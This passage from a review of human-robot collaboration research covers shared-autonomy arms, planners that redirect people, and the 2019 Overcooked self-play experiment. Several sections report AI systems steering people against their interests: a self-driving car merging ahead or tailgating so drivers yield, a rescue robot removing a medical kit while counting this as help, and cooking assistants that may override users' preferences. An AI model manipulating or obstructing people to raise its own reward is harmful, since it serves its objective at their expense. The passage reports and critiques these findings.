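| **Average rating, no collision** | 5.31 | 5.39 | 5.63 |
| **Average rating, collision** | – | 4.88 | 4.45 |

A "collision" here means that the robot's hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's. This never happened with hindsight optimisation, but the predict-then-act robot was that close 0.44% of the time. That robot stopped tracking the person's goal once it had chosen a box, so it could not react if the person changed their mind. These figures come from 21 participants, because tracking failed for five others.

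Participants stood idle for an average of 0.46 seconds with hindsight optimisation and 1.62 seconds with the fixed order. The difference is barely significant, and it is small for a task of about a minute. The predict-then-act robot did not significantly reduce idle time compared with the fixed order.

Hindsight optimisation took the longest overall. This may be partly due to its implementation, since the other two versions used a planner that could optimise a whole movement in advance. The participant usually finished before the robot, so the total time depended on the robot's speed. A developer who looked only at total time would choose the fixed order, even though its robot came too close to people in nearly half the trials and kept them waiting longer.

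Participants gave lower ratings after trials with a collision, and once the analysis accounted for collisions, the method made no significant difference. They apparently cared whether the robot got too close, not how it chose its boxes. Hindsight optimisation might therefore please people indirectly by preventing collisions, but the study did not find a significant preference for it.

### Help that takes away control

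The gift-wrapping questionnaire covered whether HERB got in the way, but not whether participants felt in control. Javdani and colleagues asked about control in two studies where the person and the program moved the same arm. In the first, ten people used joysticks to pick up objects. They were faster and used the joysticks less with hindsight optimisation than with a version that helped only once it was confident of the goal. But they felt less in control with hindsight optimisation and tended to prefer the other version, although the preference was not statistically significant. One participant disliked the feeling that the arm had "a mind of its own".

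The second study used a harder task, spearing one of three bites of food with a fork on a robot arm. Users steered with a joystick that could move the arm in only two ways at a time, and pressed a button to switch between three modes. Twenty-two people tried four levels of help: none, help only once the program was confident, hindsight optimisation, and a fully automatic arm that chose the bite itself. The version that waited until it was confident gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average, longer than the 18.5 seconds the whole job took with hindsight optimisation. By the time it did help, users had usually done the hardest part, turning the fork.

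People felt significantly less in control with each step up in autonomy. They still ranked hindsight optimisation above the confident-only version, so some were apparently willing to give up control for help with the tedious part. Full autonomy was fastest, but one person complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". When the camera had located a bite slightly wrong, hindsight optimisation kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the user tried to correct it.

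People might feel less in control only because the program sometimes gets their goal wrong. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, provide evidence against this. Their robot arm always had the right object as its goal. The direction of its movement was a mixture of the program's command and the user's:

output = α · program + (1 − α) · user

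The user's joystick set the arm's speed, and the arm moved only while the joystick was in use. Twenty-four people used the arm to pick up a can at five values of α, from 0 (no help) to 1 (the program alone chooses the direction), and rated their *sense of agency*, the feeling that their own actions cause what happens. The ratings fell as α rose.

The arm's path got shorter with more help, and the correlation between path length and sense of agency was 0.52. The amount of help, α, affects both, so the correlation does not show that people enjoy long paths. In some trials with a lot of help, the path was close to the shortest possible and the average rating was still above neutral. Collier and colleagues suggest measuring the angle between the direction the user asks for and the direction the arm takes, so that a program could detect when it is overriding someone.

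When participants could set α with a dial, their average setting was about 0.5 in just over half of 192 trials. But the dial started at 0.5, and in two-thirds of the trials nobody moved it during the task, so this is weak evidence of what they wanted. Collier and colleagues caution that disabled people, the likely users of such arms, may experience agency differently.

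## Robots that redirect people, 2016–2026

Javdani and colleagues' gift-wrapping robot chose its boxes as if its actions would not affect what the person did. But people change their plans when a robot gets in their way, and in 2016 two groups of researchers published planners that use this. Such a planner predicts how the person will react to each action the robot could take and chooses the action with the best result given that reaction, so the robot can redirect people on purpose.

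### A car that predicts how drivers will react

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a planner for a self-driving car that shares the road with a human driver. Earlier planners predicted where the driver would go and kept the car out of the way. Dragan (2017) explains in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* that this made cars too cautious. They might never join a motorway, or might get stuck at a junction where every road has a stop sign.

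The new planner needs a model of what the driver wants. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes how the team recorded people in a driving simulator and looked for a reward function that would explain their driving. It is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the lane edges and to other cars, much like the cost function that Mainprice and colleagues learned for reaching. The planner then solves one optimisation inside another:

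u_H*(u_R) = argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H), over all u_H

u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R)), over all u_R

Here x is the current state of the road, u_R is a plan for the car's steering and acceleration, and u_H is the same for the driver. R_R and R_H are the total rewards of the car and the driver. The first line gives the driver's best response to a particular plan by the car. The second gives the plan with the highest total reward for the car, taking the driver's response into account. The car carries out the first step of that plan, observes what the driver does and plans again.

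Suppose the car wants to change lanes next to a driver, with these invented rewards:

| Car | Driver | Car's reward | Driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges ahead | Keeps going | −20 | −20 |
| Merges ahead | Brakes | 5 | −4 |
| Merges behind | Keeps going | 2 | 0 |
| Merges behind | Brakes | 1 | −4 |

A planner that assumes the driver will keep going whatever happens scores merging ahead at −20 and merging behind at 2, so it merges behind. The nested planner predicts that the driver would brake to avoid a crash, which raises the score for merging ahead to 5, so it merges ahead. The driver loses 4 points, but the car's reward does not include that loss.

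The plan also depends on the driver noticing. If the probability that the driver fails to brake is q, merging ahead is worth 5 − 25q on average, which is less than 2 once q exceeds 12%. According to Sadigh, the car gives up the merge if it senses that the driver is distracted.

The car merged in front of drivers to slow them down and blocked two lanes to get them to move to a third. At a junction, it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. Nobody programmed these manoeuvres, but the researchers did choose some of the effects. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) points out that the researchers gave the car a higher reward when the driver went slower, although *Planning for Autonomous Cars* might give the impression that slowing people down was only a by-product of efficient driving.

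In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) added actions that the car takes to learn about the driver, which hindsight optimisation never takes. For example, the car inches forward at a junction to see whether it can go. They found that such probing revealed a driver's style or attention significantly better than watching did.

People also drove alongside the car in a simulator. Dragan reports that the car earned a significantly higher reward with the nested planner than with one that treated the human driver as an obstacle. This suggests that people react roughly as the model predicts. But the car's reward can rise while the other driver is worse off. The car's user is its passenger, so the driver it slows down is a bystander.

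The method assumes that the car moves first and the driver responds. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) explains that otherwise each would have to reason about the other's reasoning without end. The calculation is also slow, so each car in that study considers its influence on only one human driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed. If that driver brakes and delays the cars behind, the planner does not count the delay.

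The same kind of planning can serve the person it influences. Dragan describes a robot that hands someone a mug to put on a shelf. People tend to take a mug in whatever way is comfortable at the time, even if they then have to twist their arm to put it down. The robot therefore holds the mug so that the comfortable grasp also works for placing it on the shelf. Here the reward is the person's comfort over the whole task, so the redirection helps them if the designer has measured comfort correctly.

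### Insisting or giving way

Someone carrying a table with a robot can refuse to turn it the robot's way, whereas a driver has little choice but to brake when a car pulls in front. In 2016, Nikolaidis and colleagues built a planner for the table-carrying situation, using a model that *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes in detail. The pair can turn the table clockwise or anticlockwise, and each plan is called a *mode*. If the person and the robot follow different modes, the person switches to the robot's mode at the next step with probability α, which is called the person's *adaptability*.

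The robot does not know α, so it keeps a belief about it and updates that belief based on what the person does. If the person switches, high values of α become more likely, and if they don't, low values do. The planner accounts for what the robot will learn from each attempt.

Suppose the robot's direction would save five seconds, each attempt to insist takes two seconds, and every value of α from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. The chance that the person gives way is 1/2, so insisting saves 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5 seconds on average. If the person refuses, the chance falls to 1/3 by Bayes' rule. Insisting again would lose a third of a second on average, so the robot gives way.

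*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) applies the model to a robot arm that clears a table under a user's control. With α fixed at 0 and equal costs for all goals, the robot always helps with the user's goal. With α fixed at 1, it always goes to the goal that is best for the task. Under the full model, the robot's behavior falls between these two, depending on how the person behaves.

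In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), Nikolaidis reports that teams performed significantly better with this planner than with a robot that only adapted to the person, because many users switched to the robot's plan. Users trusted the two robots about equally. A robot that never gave way necessarily scored highest, because it always pursued the best goal, but users trusted it less.

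These results suggest that people will accept some insistence from a robot that also gives way. But α measures only whether someone gives way, and people may do so because they agree, are polite or are tired of holding the table. The robot redirects the most accommodating people most often and lets stubborn people have their way.

### Rearranging things in advance

A robot can also influence people before they start work, by rearranging objects and projecting virtual obstacles to make their goals easier to predict. To choose an arrangement, the program in *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* simulates the person's path to every possible goal and calculates the probability the robot would assign to each goal along the way. An arrangement scores well if the correct goal is much more probable than any other, and loses points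 if the robot would predict the wrong one.

If two cubes stand side by side, a hand can approach both along nearly the same line. A barrier between them makes the person go left or right sooner. In a test with 12 people and a robot arm, the barriers were 30-centimetre-long images that participants saw through a headset. When the robot had seen less than half of a reach, its predictions were significantly more accurate with rearranged cubes and added barriers than in the original layout. With half of the training data, its accuracy was already around 90%.

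The person can still choose any cube, but cannot always take the most direct route to it. In a cooking game that 20 people played alone, the researchers included separate kitchens that minimised walking distance, because the layout that makes people easiest to predict is not necessarily the most efficient. In a real kitchen, a more predictable layout would help the robot predict what the cook will do, but the cook would do any extra walking.

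Rearranging things can also slow a person down if they do not notice the change. Suppose a cook needs five steps to fetch flour from a cupboard, and an assistant moves the flour to the counter behind them, one step away. The cook saves four steps if they see the move, but otherwise they walk to the cupboard, find it empty and have to search for the flour, which takes longer than if the assistant had done nothing.

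*Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) presents a planner that rules out such help. In its example, a rescue commander is looking for a medical kit in a building where a robot is already at work. The robot may change things only if the commander's best plan then takes less work than acting alone, and it must make sure the commander knows enough to follow that plan. Within these limits, the planner balances the commander's remaining work against the time spent waiting for the robot. In one simulated search, the commander's work fell from 15 units to 3 with a joint plan of 14 steps, or to 5 with a plan of eight steps.

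Kulkarni and colleagues showed people illustrated versions of the search and asked what the robot was doing. Only 6 of 31 participants thought it was helping when it moved the kit without showing what was in its wagon, compared with 25 when it showed them. In a second study, 24 of 27 participants thought the robot was helping when it announced that it had cleared some rooms, and 6 did when it made no announcement. Participants also rated the task as much easier when the robot revealed what it had done. They judged pictures rather than searching a building, so the studies show that people easily miss help, but not how much time they lose as a result.

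The second study also shows how the definition of cost affects what counts as help. The commander's goal is to find all the medical kits on the floor. The robot collects two, announces that four rooms are empty, leaves one kit in the fifth room and takes the other away. The cost falls because the commander now has only one room to search, so this is successful help by the planner's rules. But the commander may never learn that there was a second kit, and would probably not consider this help if they needed both.

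### Learning to steer in cooking games

The planners above start with a model of the person that researchers wrote or fitted for the task. A program can also learn how to influence people. In *Learning to influence human behavior with offline reinforcement learning* (2023), Hong, Levine and Dragan proposed having the program learn this offline, which means from recorded behaviour instead of by trying things out with people.

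Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, use no human data. Their method, *influence-based team steering*, begins with five teams of artificial players that practise a cooking game. A player earns points for soup, plus a bonus if its action, such as putting an onion within a teammate's reach, makes a teammate more likely to make an important move within four steps. Another bonus encourages the teams to play differently from each other.

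The bonus rewards making follow-up moves more likely, rather than handovers themselves. In a kitchen for three players, teams with this bonus scored 155.5 on average, compared with 105.1 without it. When Sheng and Paleja rewarded every handover instead, the average dropped to 48.0, which shows that influencing a teammate does not always help them. Some teams may have got stuck passing things back and forth to collect the reward.

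A second program learns to tell the teams apart by watching 20 steps of play. It gives each team m a probability p(m) according to how closely the current game resembles that team's play. Each team also has a quality score S(m) between 0 and 1, based on how well it did. The estimated quality of the current game is

Q = Σ p(m) · S(m)

The assistant trains with players from these teams. It earns the usual points plus half of any increase in Q over the next ten steps, with no penalty if Q falls.

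Suppose there are only two teams. One works as an assembly line and has a quality of 0.9, and the other has everyone working alone and a quality of 0.4. If the current game looks 30% like the assembly line and 70% like the other team, Q is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. If the assistant gets its partner to start passing onions and the percentages swap, Q rises to 0.75 and the assistant earns a bonus of 0.1. The quality scores come entirely from games between artificial players, so a human partner's preferences don't affect them.

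Sheng and Paleja tested the assistant with 30 people. Ten played with it one-on-one, and the other 20 played in pairs with the assistant as a third player. Everyone also played with two other assistants, MEP and GAMMA, which had trained with varied artificial partners but without steering. Participants could not talk during the game, and the assistants could not move faster than the participants.

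The steering assistant was significantly better in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size:

| | Steering | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One person, kitchen with a long chain of steps** | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| **Two people, kitchen where players depend on each other for items** | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

The improvements over MEP are 16% and 10%, which is encouraging for a method that uses no human data, but the study had only ten teams of each size. The bonus for influencing teammates also changed the partners the assistants trained with, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from steering people. In the games with two people, participants still trusted the artificial teammates less than the human ones.

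### Practising with partners who adapt

An assistant that has practised only with fixed partners may do badly with people, who adapt to it. People have even learned to work around agents trained by self-play. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with *nested training*, in which an agent practises with partners that have already learned to adapt. In the paper's cooking game, each of the three possible salads needs one ingredient from each player, so the two players must settle on the same salad without talking.

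Training has three levels:

| Level | Practises with | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Nobody, because the researchers write its rules | Follows a fixed plan |
| **1** | Several level-0 players | Waits to see which salad its partner is making, then follows |
| **2** | Several level-1 players, which no longer learn | Chooses a salad first, so that its partner can follow |

In the ring-shaped corridor, two copies of the policy that waits and follows never finish. Nested training avoids this because the level-2 agent trains with partners that wait, so it learns to go first. It chose a salad before its partner in 79.6% of games, and when it led, its partner made the same salad 84% of the time. When some partners could make only certain salads, it learned to hold up an ingredient and see how they reacted, much as the car inches forward at a junction.

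Freezing the lower levels also stops the players from developing private signals. Agents that learned simultaneously succeeded in every game with their training partners, but in only about 19% of games with others. The level-2 agent succeeded in 82% of games with new adaptive partners, compared with 63% for a version trained only with fixed partners.

Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play with the level-2 agent and with PACE, the strongest rival method. The pairs delivered a salad in 79.6% of games with the level-2 agent and 52.0% with PACE. The level-2 agent also improved over the five games in a round, while PACE did not. Participants felt less time pressure with the level-2 agent and found it more adaptive, even though it had learned to lead. People may be less bothered by being led when the agent makes its choice clear early. The result is good evidence for practising with adaptive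 partners, but the game had only three salads and the players could not use words to agree on one.

### Better habits or unwanted ones

People disagree about whether assistants should steer the people they work with. One argument for it is that assistants influence people anyway. Sadigh and colleagues note that a car affects what other drivers do whether or not its planner accounts for this. Steering can also improve a poor routine, as in Sriraman and colleagues' example of the new chef. If a cook carries every onion round the counter because nobody has thought of passing them across, an assistant that starts passing them saves the cook the walk.

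Critics can reply that a planner may influence people in ways they would resent. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) describes a car that wants to overtake a human driver. With a short-term planner, the car speeds up, then brakes and stays behind. With a planner that also considers the longer term, it tries "tailgating" until the driver changes lane, then overtakes. This counts as a success in the study, which measures whether the car gets in front. An assistant can also redirect people without persuasion, by removing their other options.

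One remedy is to include the other person's reward when planning. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* does this and calls the version that considers only the car's reward "selfish". In the lane-change example above, merging ahead gives the car and the driver a total of 5 − 4 = 1 point, while merging behind gives them 2, so a planner that adds the two rewards would merge behind. This works only if the planner has an accurate model of what the person wants.

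In a cooking game, the two players already share a reward, so adding their rewards together changes nothing, and the score still doesn't measure whether a cook welcomed a new routine. A cook who wanted to practise making a soup from start to finish may spend the whole game handing over onions while the score goes up. Sheng and Paleja warn that an assistant like theirs could put the task reward ahead of users' preferences or disrupt the way people already work together.

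The delivery rate in Biswas and colleagues' study counts any of the three salads as a success, so an agent that always imposed its own choice could score just as well as one that followed the participant's. Experimenters could distinguish the two by asking each participant to name a favourite before the game starts and counting how often the pair makes it. Biswas and colleagues plan to study partners with such private preferences next.

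## Why self-play failed with people in the 2019 cooking experiment

Biswas and colleagues' agent learned to lead because it practised with partners that adapt. The best-known game-playing programs of the 2010s had learned mostly by playing other programs, often past versions of themselves, and by 2019 they could compete with human experts at Go, StarCraft and the team battle game Dota. Carroll and colleagues built a cooking game to test whether self-play also produces good partners. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with people.

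### Why mistakes cost more when the reward is shared

In a *zero-sum* game, one player gains exactly what the other loses. An agent can plan for such a game by assuming that its opponent will always make the most damaging reply. Each of the agent's moves then has a guaranteed minimum, and the agent picks the move with the highest one:

v = maxₐ minₕ r(a, h)

Here a is the agent's move, h is the opponent's reply and r is the agent's reward. If the opponent makes a different reply, the reward cannot fall below v, because v is the reward when the opponent makes the worst reply for the agent.

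Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent goes left or right, and then the person goes left or right. The agent goes right because it gets at least 3 there. If the person mistakenly goes right too, the agent gets 7.

When the agent and the person share a reward, an agent that assumes perfect play takes the maximum over the person's moves instead of the minimum, because it assumes the person will help it reach the best outcome. In the second example, the best outcome, 8, is on the left. The agent goes left, the person makes the wrong reply, and both get 1, the lowest reward in the game. Because the agent planned for the highest possible reward, a mistake by the person can only lower the reward they get.

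An agent that allowed for mistakes might choose differently. Suppose going right earns 5 whatever the person does. If the person makes a mistake with probability q, going left earns 8 − 7q on average, so going right is better once q exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. To choose, the agent needs an estimate of q for people, and games with copies of itself don't provide one.

CHAI (2019), the research centre that announced the paper, explains that an agent in a competitive game will still win if it fails to predict a human opponent's poor move, but the same failure can be a big problem in a cooperative game.

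Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, later described another difference in an interview on the podcast TalkRL. In a competitive game, a copy of the agent can exploit any weakness in its strategy, so training pushes the agent to fix it. In a game with a shared reward, training doesn't push two copies to change once they earn the maximum together, however badly either would play with someone else.

Shah points out that training the agent with a hostile partner does not solve this problem in the cooking game, because the partner can stand in front of the serving counter. The agent then cannot deliver any soup, so it earns nothing whatever it does.

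Agents that train together can also settle on signals that nobody else understands. Carroll and colleagues give an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about their cards. Two programs learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. A person who took the hint as a statement about colour would not know to play that card.

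### The cooking game and its five kitchens

The experiment used a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*, without most of its recipes and equipment. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and take it to the serving counter. Both players then get 20 points. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact" with whatever they are facing, for example to pick up an onion or put one in a pot. Onions and plates come from dispensers that never run out.

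The five kitchens, or *layouts*, call for different kinds of coordination:

| Layout | Kitchen | What the players have to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | A small shared room | Avoid bumping into each other |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | Each player is better placed for some jobs than for others | Choose the jobs they are well placed for |
| **Coordination Ring** | A narrow corridor round a central counter | Travel between opposite corners without blocking each other |
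| **Forced Coordination** | Two separate areas, so neither player can make and serve a soup alone | Agree on who supplies what |
| **Counter Circuit** | A longer loop round a counter | Notice that they can pass onions across instead of carrying them round |

Collisions matter most in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. In Forced Coordination, the players can't collide, but one can leave the other with nothing to do.

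In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, an agent that assumes its partner plays perfectly can make a sensible plan that fails with a person. Suppose one pot contains a finished soup and the other still needs an onion. The person is well placed to add the onion and the agent to deliver the soup, but the person is standing near the plates and seems about to fetch one. The agent predicts that the person will turn round for an onion, so it keeps walking towards its own plate dispenser. They may both end up with a plate for the same soup while the other pot still needs an onion.

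The game became a standard test. By November 2026, researchers had used it in more than 700 papers on coordination with unfamiliar partners, according to Zhang and colleagues.

### Building a stand-in for the person

The agents needed far more practice than people could give them, so Carroll and colleagues built models of human players. They recruited pairs of people online and recorded them playing each layout together. They discarded games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could achieve alone (220 points, or 11 soups, in Cramped Room), so the models learned from people who cooperated reasonably well. Between 12 and 17 games remained for each layout, each lasting about 1,200 steps.

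The researchers used *behaviour cloning*, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. A small neural network receives a description of the current situation and gives a probability for each of the six actions. The description consists of 64 numbers that the researchers chose by hand, such as the player's distance from the other cook, the nearest onion and the nearest pot with a finished soup. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

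−log π(x | s)

where s is the situation, x is what the person actually did and π(x | s) is the probability that the network gave to that action. If a player stepped left and the network had given that a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it had given only 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The network therefore learns to avoid being confidently wrong.

For each layout, the researchers randomly split the games into two groups and trained a separate model on each. They used one model to train agents. They kept the other, the *human proxy*, out of training and used it in tests in place of a real person, so an agent that had only learned the training model's quirks would gain little. The researchers trained several versions of each model and picked a pair by hand so that the proxy scored slightly higher than the training model, because they expected an imitation to play a little worse than the people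 it copies.

The models were crude and sometimes repeated the same action forever, for example by walking into each other, so the researchers made a model act at random after it had been stuck in one place for three steps. When paired with themselves, most of the models scored about as well as an average person on the first three layouts, but much worse on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

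The cloned models also varied less in how they played than people did. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares the models' games with the original human games on three of the layouts, measuring each player's share of the soups delivered and of the onions put in pots. The models did not cover the full range of ways that people divided the work, so an agent can do well with a cloned model and still be unprepared for some people.

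### Training an agent for people

To train the human-aware agent, the researchers treated the human model as part of the kitchen. If the assistant takes action y in situation s, the probability that the next situation is s′ becomes

P(s′ | s, y) = Σₓ π(x | s) · T(s′ | s, x, y)

where the sum runs over the person's six possible actions and T is the game's transition rule. The problem now has only one player, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning program can search for the best response to the model by trial and error.

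Self-play puts the agent's own policy in place of π in the formula, so the agent learns the wrong odds for what happens next and practises for a slightly different game from the one it will play with people. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, compared training with the wrong kind of partner to having the wrong transition rule.

Training with the human model from the start often failed. The model could already cook, so the agent let it earn the points and never learned to play well itself. On every layout except Forced Coordination, the researchers therefore began with self-play so the agent would learn to cook. They then gradually replaced the agent's copies with the human model to give it practice with something closer to a person. In Cramped Room, they made this change between steps 500,000 and 3 million.

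The researchers compared six kinds of agent:

| Agent | Whom it trains or plans with |
|---|---|
| **Self-play** | Copies of itself |
| **Population** | Two other agents that are learning at the same time |
| **Joint planner** | No training partner; it finds a near-optimal plan for both players and assumes the partner will follow it |
| **Imitator** | No training partner; it is the training model itself, used as an agent |
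| **Human-aware** | The training model |
| **Gold standard** | The human proxy |

In the population method, three agents practise in every possible pairing. At intervals, the program replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best one and randomly changes some of the copy's training settings. The three agents learn together and have the same kind of neural network, so they can still settle on shared habits. This may limit how much practising with several partners helps them cope with a new one.

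The joint planner carried out only the first step of its plan, then replanned based on what its partner did. The researchers also built a human-aware planner, which used the training model to predict the partner's moves.

The gold standard provides an estimate of how well any agent could do with the proxy.

### What happened with the human proxy

Carroll and colleagues trained each learning agent five times and tested every version in 100 games of 400 steps. The self-play agents scored highly with copies of themselves, and the population agents scored highly with members of their own population. With the human proxy, both scored so much lower that they struggled to match even the imitator. The human-aware agent did much better with the proxy and came closer to the gold standard.

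Part of the fall was unavoidable, because the proxy is a slower cook than a well-trained agent. The gold standard makes it possible to separate this from failures of coordination. Write A for the self-play agent, P for the proxy and G for the gold standard:

J(A, A) − J(P, A) = [J(A, A) − J(P, G)] + [J(P, G) − J(P, A)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the self-play agent scores 200 with its copy and 90 with the proxy, while the gold standard scores 150 with the proxy. Of the 110 points lost, 50 are due to the weaker partner, and a better-adapted agent could have earned the other 60. In the actual experiment, the self-play agents scored well below the gold standard, so the proxy's lack of skill could not explain the whole drop.

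Copying people makes an agent somewhat compatible with them, but a good partner often has to do something different from what the person is doing, such as fetching a plate while the person brings onions. The human-aware agent learned from the same recordings as the imitator but scored higher, because it used the model to predict its partner and then learned how to respond.

These tests probably overstate how well the human-aware agent would work with real people. The training model and the proxy were built from the same pool of players with the same training method, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the two are probably more like each other than like a real person.

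### How a planner got stuck

Planning required so much computation that the researchers could test it on only two layouts. Like self-play, the joint planner scored well with itself and badly with the proxy, apparently because its plans assumed a perfectly efficient partner, and the proxy moved much more slowly.

A planner that knew the proxy's exact policy did much better. But a planner given the training model often got stuck in loops when tested with the proxy, and earned little or nothing for the rest of the game.

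The loops occurred because all the agents in these tests, including the human models, always took their most probable action. If the same situation occurred twice, both players would make the same moves again, and the situation would keep coming back. The researchers made the human models deterministic in this way because a planner that allowed for every action the partner might take would have too many futures to search.

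Suppose a planner is carrying a plate and the proxy is standing in its way. The training model predicts that the partner will step aside, so the planner waits one step for the path to clear. The proxy's most probable action is to stand still, so nothing changes, and the planner makes the same prediction and waits again. If the proxy instead had a one-in-ten chance of moving at each step, the pair would be stuck for about ten steps on average.

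The human-aware agent trained by reinforcement learning used the same imperfect model but had less of this problem. During training, the model chose actions according to their probabilities, so the agent had practised with a partner that sometimes did something unlikely. An approximate human model can therefore help an agent, but a planner that treats the model's most likely prediction as certain may do very badly when that prediction is wrong.

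### Sixty people in the same kitchens

The researchers then recruited 60 people online, aged 20 to 59. Each person played with only one type of agent (self-play, population or human-aware) and completed all five layouts in the same order.

The human-aware agent scored higher than both the self-play agent and the population agent in three layouts, and about the same as the better of the two in the rest. The effect of agent type was significant in an analysis of variance, which compares differences between groups with the variation within them, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01. In follow-up comparisons, the human-aware agent did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). In some layouts, people scored higher with the human-aware agent than pairs of people did together.

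The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest because Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games before the analysis. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In others, people mainly watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers thought these players were testing the agent's limits because they knew their partner was a program.

When the researchers included these games, the overall effect shrank to F(2,250) = 4.10. (The paper reports p < .01, but these values give a p of about .018.) The human-aware agent still did significantly better than the population agent, but its lead over self-play was no longer significant (p = .06). Removing people who were not trying to cook is reasonable when measuring how well the agents cooperate. But people may also test a household robot by standing in front of it, and the main result does not cover people who do this.

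A NeurIPS reviewer noted that the error bars were clearly separate in only two layouts. Another warned that the layouts always came in the same order, so people may have done better on later ones because of practice. Every group used the same order, so this cannot by itself explain the human-aware agent's lead, but it makes comparisons between layouts less reliable. People also played with a slightly earlier version of the agents than the published simulations used, because the researchers later improved the training settings without repeating the study.

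Carroll and colleagues suspect that the results varied between layouts because the quality of the human models varied. In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, the training model imitated people well, and the human-aware agent beat both rivals. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the model was poor, so the agent had learned to expect the wrong behavior from its partner. Training can also fail in other ways, as in Asymmetric Advantages, where the agent in one of the two starting positions had learned to leave most of the hard work to the human model.

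The researchers also measured how well each model predicted the 60 people's moves, using the same loss as in behaviour cloning. The two cloned models predicted them fairly well, but the self-play and population agents did so poorly. An agent that gave a person's actual move almost no chance would have received an enormous loss, so the researchers treated every probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which limits the loss for one move to 6.9. This helped the self-play and population agents most, because they most often gave very low probabilities to the moves people made. Their losses were still higher than the cloned models', which supports the idea that they failed with people partly because people did not behave like their training partners.

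### Collisions on the ring

Carroll and colleagues also watched the games to see what went wrong. They present their observations as speculation and do not count how often each behaviour occurred, but they describe the study's clearest cases of obstruction.

On the ring, the self-play and population agents usually moved in one direction for each part of the job, while people had no fixed direction. When a person met an agent head-on, as in the corridor example, the agent kept trying to go forward and collided with them repeatedly until the person gave way.

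The self-play agent's choice was sometimes right. In a later study with real people on the ring, Sarkar and colleagues looked at the moments when the best move depended on the partner's convention, and found that the convention from ordinary self-play worked well in half of them. An agent that knows only this convention will therefore often seem cooperative, then block the person as soon as they do something else.

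Training with a human model made the human-aware agent more flexible, and it could lead or follow. When it carried onions to the pots, it tended to take whichever route fitted the person's choice. But when it carried a plate to collect a soup, it kept to the shorter path even if someone was in the way, so it could still obstruct people.

An agent can also obstruct someone by waiting for them. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot. A person might start filling the bottom pot while the agent waited for them to deal with the soup in the top one. The human-aware agent had learned to use either pot, depending on the situation.

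Some people learned to work around the rigid agents. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population agents always left the pot by the same route after picking up a soup, even if the person blocked it and another was open. People noticed this and moved out of the way in advance. Carroll and colleagues think this learning helps explain why the differences between agents were smaller with people than with the proxy, which never adapts.

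People's ability to adapt makes the score harder to interpret. Once a person learns to stand somewhere else, the collisions stop and the score recovers, but the person still has to work around the agent. The human-aware agent gained less from people adapting, partly because they had less to work around. It also couldn't learn to rely on this, because the model it trained with didn't adapt.

### Was it the human data or the variety?

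Carroll and colleagues suggest an alternative explanation for their main result. A cloned human model behaves more randomly than a well-trained copy of the agent, so it leads the agent into many situations that would never occur in self-play. The human-aware agent may have done better only because it had trained in a wider range of situations. If so, a partner that made random mistakes might have worked just as well, and developers would not need recordings of people.

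The researchers thought unfamiliar situations were unlikely to explain the failure. Population training is supposed to make agents more robust, yet the population agents failed in the same way as the self-play agents. The joint planner also did badly with the human proxy, even though it can make a new plan from any situation.

The planner is the better evidence. It shows that an agent can know what to do in every situation and still fail because it is wrong about its partner. But it is little help in judging how much of the *learning* agents' trouble came from unfamiliar situations. The population result is weaker, because three agents that learn together may not produce much variety. A more direct test would compare the human model with an equally random partner that does not resemble a person. One NeurIPS reviewer mentions that the researchers' reply to the reviews compared their method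 with a "noisy optimality condition", but does not give the result.

Two years later, some of the same researchers used cloned human models to train agents and started some of the practice games in situations taken from games between people (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*). The extra variety helped the agents pass tests with unusual situations but lowered their average reward in ordinary games. Because these agents still practised with human models, the study does not show whether variety could replace those models.

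In their original paper, Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each layout, so an agent could succeed by memorising habits that worked in one kitchen, such as always using the top pot. As a stronger test, they suggested training a single agent on arbitrary layouts. It would encounter far more situations, and habits tied to one kitchen would stop working. Self-play might then lead it to the same general ways of coordinating that people use, without any human data.

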